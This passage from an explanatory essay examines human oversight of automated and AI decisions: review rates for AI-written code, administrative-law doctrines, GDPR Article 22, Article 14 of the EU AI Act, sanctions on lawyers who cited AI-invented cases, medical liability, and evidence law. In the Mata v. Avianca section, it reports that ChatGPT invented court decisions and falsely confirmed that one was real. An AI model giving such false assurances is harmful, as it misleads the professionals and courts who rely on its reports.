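| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Before the mandate, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before the mandate, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review. The number with a written human comment still rose, from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were therefore doing more work, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

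Reviewers do not seem to have been especially lenient towards AI. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, but they received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get through review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of the AI-assisted ones, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor.

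Evidence from other projects is mixed. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents were accepted faster than human ones on average, but those from four of the five drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Faster acceptance may mean that reviewers are careless, or that people give agents smaller and simpler tasks.

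At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all He and colleagues claim. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so this measure leaves out undiscovered security flaws and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality, because it would stay high if reviewers approved everything unread.

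The comments are an imperfect guide too. A reviewer may read a change closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, while another may comment on a variable's name and miss a serious flaw. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance raised more minor issues but found no more serious defects. A company could measure how well its reviewers check by adding known defects to a sample of changes, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing any they miss before release.

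## What the law asks of the person who signs off

A software company can decide how much code its reviewers may approve unread, but a public official has less freedom. A statute usually gives the power to decide to a particular office-holder, and courts can cancel a decision that somebody else effectively made. Data protection law, the EU's AI Act and professional rules add other duties. Few of these rules require the person signing off to check whether each recommendation is right, though courts come close to requiring this of lawyers who cite cases.

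### Dictation and fettering

In common-law countries, an official who has discretion must exercise it herself. She acts under dictation if she lets someone who has no power over the decision make it for her. She fetters her discretion if she applies a policy so rigidly that nothing about the case could change the result.

A leading English case involves both faults. In *H. Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970) (unrelated to the Israeli targeting system), a company wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide its appeal, but he refused permission because his policy was to do so whenever the agriculture minister objected to digging on land of this kind. The High Court quashed the refusal. The housing minister could consult his colleague and give that objection great weight, but he could not let it decide the appeal.

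An official who always enters a system's output seems to be in the housing minister's position, with a program in place of the colleague. But a default is lawful if the official remains open to exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), the House of Lords accepted that the Board could have a policy of refusing grants for items costing less than £25, provided it would listen to anyone with something new to say. A benefits office could therefore tell its officers to follow the program by default, but they would still have to consider a claimant's letter about something the program had not taken into account.

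The two doctrines also apply only where the official has discretion. They cover the decision whether to waive a €3,000 debt because collecting it would be unjust, but not whether a claimant earned more than €1,800 in March, which is a question of fact. A legislature can also allow a computer to make decisions, as section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 does for benefits if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation.

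Without such a statute, an output that nobody has thought about may not count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel most of the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but the Federal Court held by two to one that the tax office had never decided to cancel the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. The same rule can protect people from refusals that no official has considered, but in this case the taxpayer lost a concession he had relied on.

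### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

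Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article just by having an employee click "approve". Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the system's output and has no real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

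By this test, the 916 grants in the benefits office are solely automated if officers accept them unread, even though that is the best policy on the earlier figures. The policy can still be lawful, but because the officer's click would not count as human review, the office would need a law that authorises automated grants, with safeguards for the claimant.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to say how much weight it gave each item. It argued that lenders made the decisions.

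The Court relied on its observation that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would also be less protected. The law firm TLT explains that SCHUFA would not have to tell her about the logic involved, and the bank could not because it did not have that information. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

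The judgment leaves open how closely a lender must follow a score to draw strongly on it, and a high agreement rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate. But under the ruling, a vendor can't avoid the article just by calling its output advice. If officers almost always follow a purchased score, the company that produced it may be making the decisions.

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". People must be able to learn about a significant automated decision, comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

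Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. According to the law firm Keystone Law, the involvement must be active and genuine, and the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. A monthly audit would not count, however thorough, because it comes too late. Review by an officer who may only report her doubts to someone else would not count either, because she lacks the authority to change the outcome.

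The details could still change. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published *What is ADM?* (2026) as draft guidance in March. The law firm Edwin Coe says a statutory code of practice will follow the final version. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for secondary legislation that defines "meaningful". The regulator's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

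### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR determines when a decision counts as automated, while the EU's AI Act regulates how people supervise a system. Article 14 of the Act applies to high-risk systems, including those that authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and those that lenders use to score borrowers. The companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

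The person who signs off must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias. Deployers, the organisations using the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This division of duties is sensible because the provider can build an override button, but only the deployer can give an officer enough time to decide whether to press it.

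Awareness offers only weak protection, however. The students in Skitka's simulated flights knew that their computer made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong directives. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a deployer could train its staff about automation bias without finding out whether the training helped them resist it.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Few statutes require a check of each output, as this one does.

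Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

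Professional duties fall on the individual who signs, and courts have explained them most fully in cases involving lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz, the lawyer for a passenger suing an airline over an injury, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented six court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca did not check the cases. When the airline's lawyers could not find them, the two men submitted supposed texts of the decisions, which also came from ChatGPT. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes.

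Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but under the American rules of civil procedure, a lawyer's signature certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. LoDuca had known Schwartz for over 25 years and trusted his work, but this did not excuse him. The judge also wrote that invented cases waste the time of opponents and courts, may deprive the client of genuine arguments, and put real judges' names on opinions they never wrote.

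The English High Court took a similar position in June 2025, when it considered *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* together. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it in their work, whether they did the research themselves or relied on someone else's. It compared this to checking a trainee's work, and justified the duty by citing the administration of justice and public confidence in it.

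In September 2025 a California appeal court went further in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, where nearly all the quotations in an opening brief were invented. It fined the lawyer $10,000 and held that the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every authority a brief cites. Confirming that a case exists is not enough, since a real case may not support the point it is cited for. The court refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because its lawyers had not noticed the invented citations either.

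In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and said that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance of the risks. Her evasive answers also counted against her, much as trying to defend the invented cases had counted against the lawyers in *Mata*.

The duty to check citations is easy to justify by comparing costs. Suppose looking up a citation costs €10 of a lawyer's time and always reveals an invented case, which would otherwise do €5,000 of harm. The check is then worth its cost whenever more than one citation in 500 is false. The same reasoning would not justify re-reading everything a program produces. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) advises that the verification required depends on the tool and the task. It treats testing a program's summaries against a sample of contracts as compatible with competent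 practice, so a lawyer who has done this may not need to read every other contract herself.

### Doctors who follow or reject advice

A doctor usually can't look up whether a diagnosis is right, and she may face a claim whichever way she decides. Suppose a program recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. If she gives it and the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer will ask why she followed the program. She will face the opposite question if she gives the usual dose and the disease progresses.

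In English law, a doctor is not negligent merely because she followed a wrong recommendation or rejected a right one. Under *Bolam* (1957), she is not negligent if she acted in a way that a responsible body of medical opinion would accept, and under *Bolitho* (1997) that opinion must itself withstand logical analysis. A court therefore asks whether a competent doctor could have made the same decision with the information available. A doctor who gave ten times the normal dose without asking why would probably fail this test, while one who missed a rare disease that the program had also missed might well pass it.

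This standard gives doctors a reason to prefer conventional treatment even when a program could do better. Price, Gerke and Cohen made this point about American law in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A doctor who rejects unusual advice and follows the standard of care is generally not liable, even if the advice was right, so the law encourages her to use AI to confirm decisions rather than improve them. As the evidence for a program accumulates, using it may become part of the standard of care, and ignoring it would then carry the greater legal risk.

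Jurors may not apply the standard so neatly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of dose had harmed a patient. Participants found the doctor's decision more reasonable when she accepted a program's advice to give standard treatment than when she rejected it. When the program advised non-standard treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor. Participants read only short written cases, without a trial or expert witnesses, but their reactions suggest that a doctor who overrides a program should record her reasons at the time.

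### The presumption that the computer was working

Courts in England and Wales also presume, in criminal cases, that a computer that produced evidence was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains the history of this rule. Under section 69 of a 1984 statute, a computer-produced document was admissible only if the party relying on it could show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. The Law Commission recommended repealing section 69 in 1997, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it worked.

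Section 69 required a limited credentials check in every case, whereas the presumption requires none until someone raises a doubt. But a defendant may need the system's records to raise one, and the prosecution or its supplier may hold them, as happened in the Horizon cases. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords debate from March 2026 in which Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

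The main argument against reform, which the UK government made in January 2025, is that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could delay trials, because almost all criminal cases involve some computer evidence. The Ministry of Justice therefore proposed to limit any change to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program. The change would not cover text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. Excluding breathalyser readings is questionable, because a breathalyser calculates its result rather than just recording it.

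Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment, which the Lords debated in March, would have answered most of the objection about cost. According to Parallel Parliament, it would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Only disputed evidence would have needed much attention. Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that France, Germany and India all have stricter requirements and that their criminal courts still function. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated that she would address the problem through procedural rules.

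The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved narrower draft amendments, for ministers to discuss with the peers, that would promote compliance with existing conditions for hearsay and computer evidence. Under one of those conditions, a party using a machine's output that depends on information a person supplied must prove that the information was accurate. This helps if somebody typed in a wrong figure, but not if the software made an error in adding up the figures. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, left the part on hearsay unchanged, and the presumption remains.

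In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules postponed action on a proposed Rule 707, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). The rule would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many of these laws depend on a person noticing when the system is wrong. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they have two faults. First, experiments on automation bias and poorly chosen overrides suggest that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because having a human reviewer makes a system seem safe. If the system harms someone, the agency and the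 vendor can blame the reviewer, who had little control over it.

Green would shift the burden to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the case. The United States seems to be moving the other way. Tech Policy Press describes a human in the loop as the default safeguard in federal and state proposals.

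A defender of oversight can reply that the experiments mostly show how people perform under poor conditions, and that organisations can create better conditions and test them. The hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores when they could consult the original records, and people catch more errors when an explanation is quick to check. An office can also test its own reviewers with planted errors. If officers corrected 30 of 50 planted wrong refusals, their true correction rate would probably be between 46% and 74%. That is far above the 4% needed to make reading refusals worthwhile in the earlier example, though a court or regulator might still think it too low when people could lose their homes.

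This answers Green's first point only for offices that run such a test and act on the result. He could accept it, since he asks for this kind of evidence. The remaining disagreement would be about whether an agency may use a system before it has that evidence. The reply is weaker against his second point. If a program refuses people because of their race, officers who correct 60% of those refusals still leave 40% in place, and the agency should not have been using the program.
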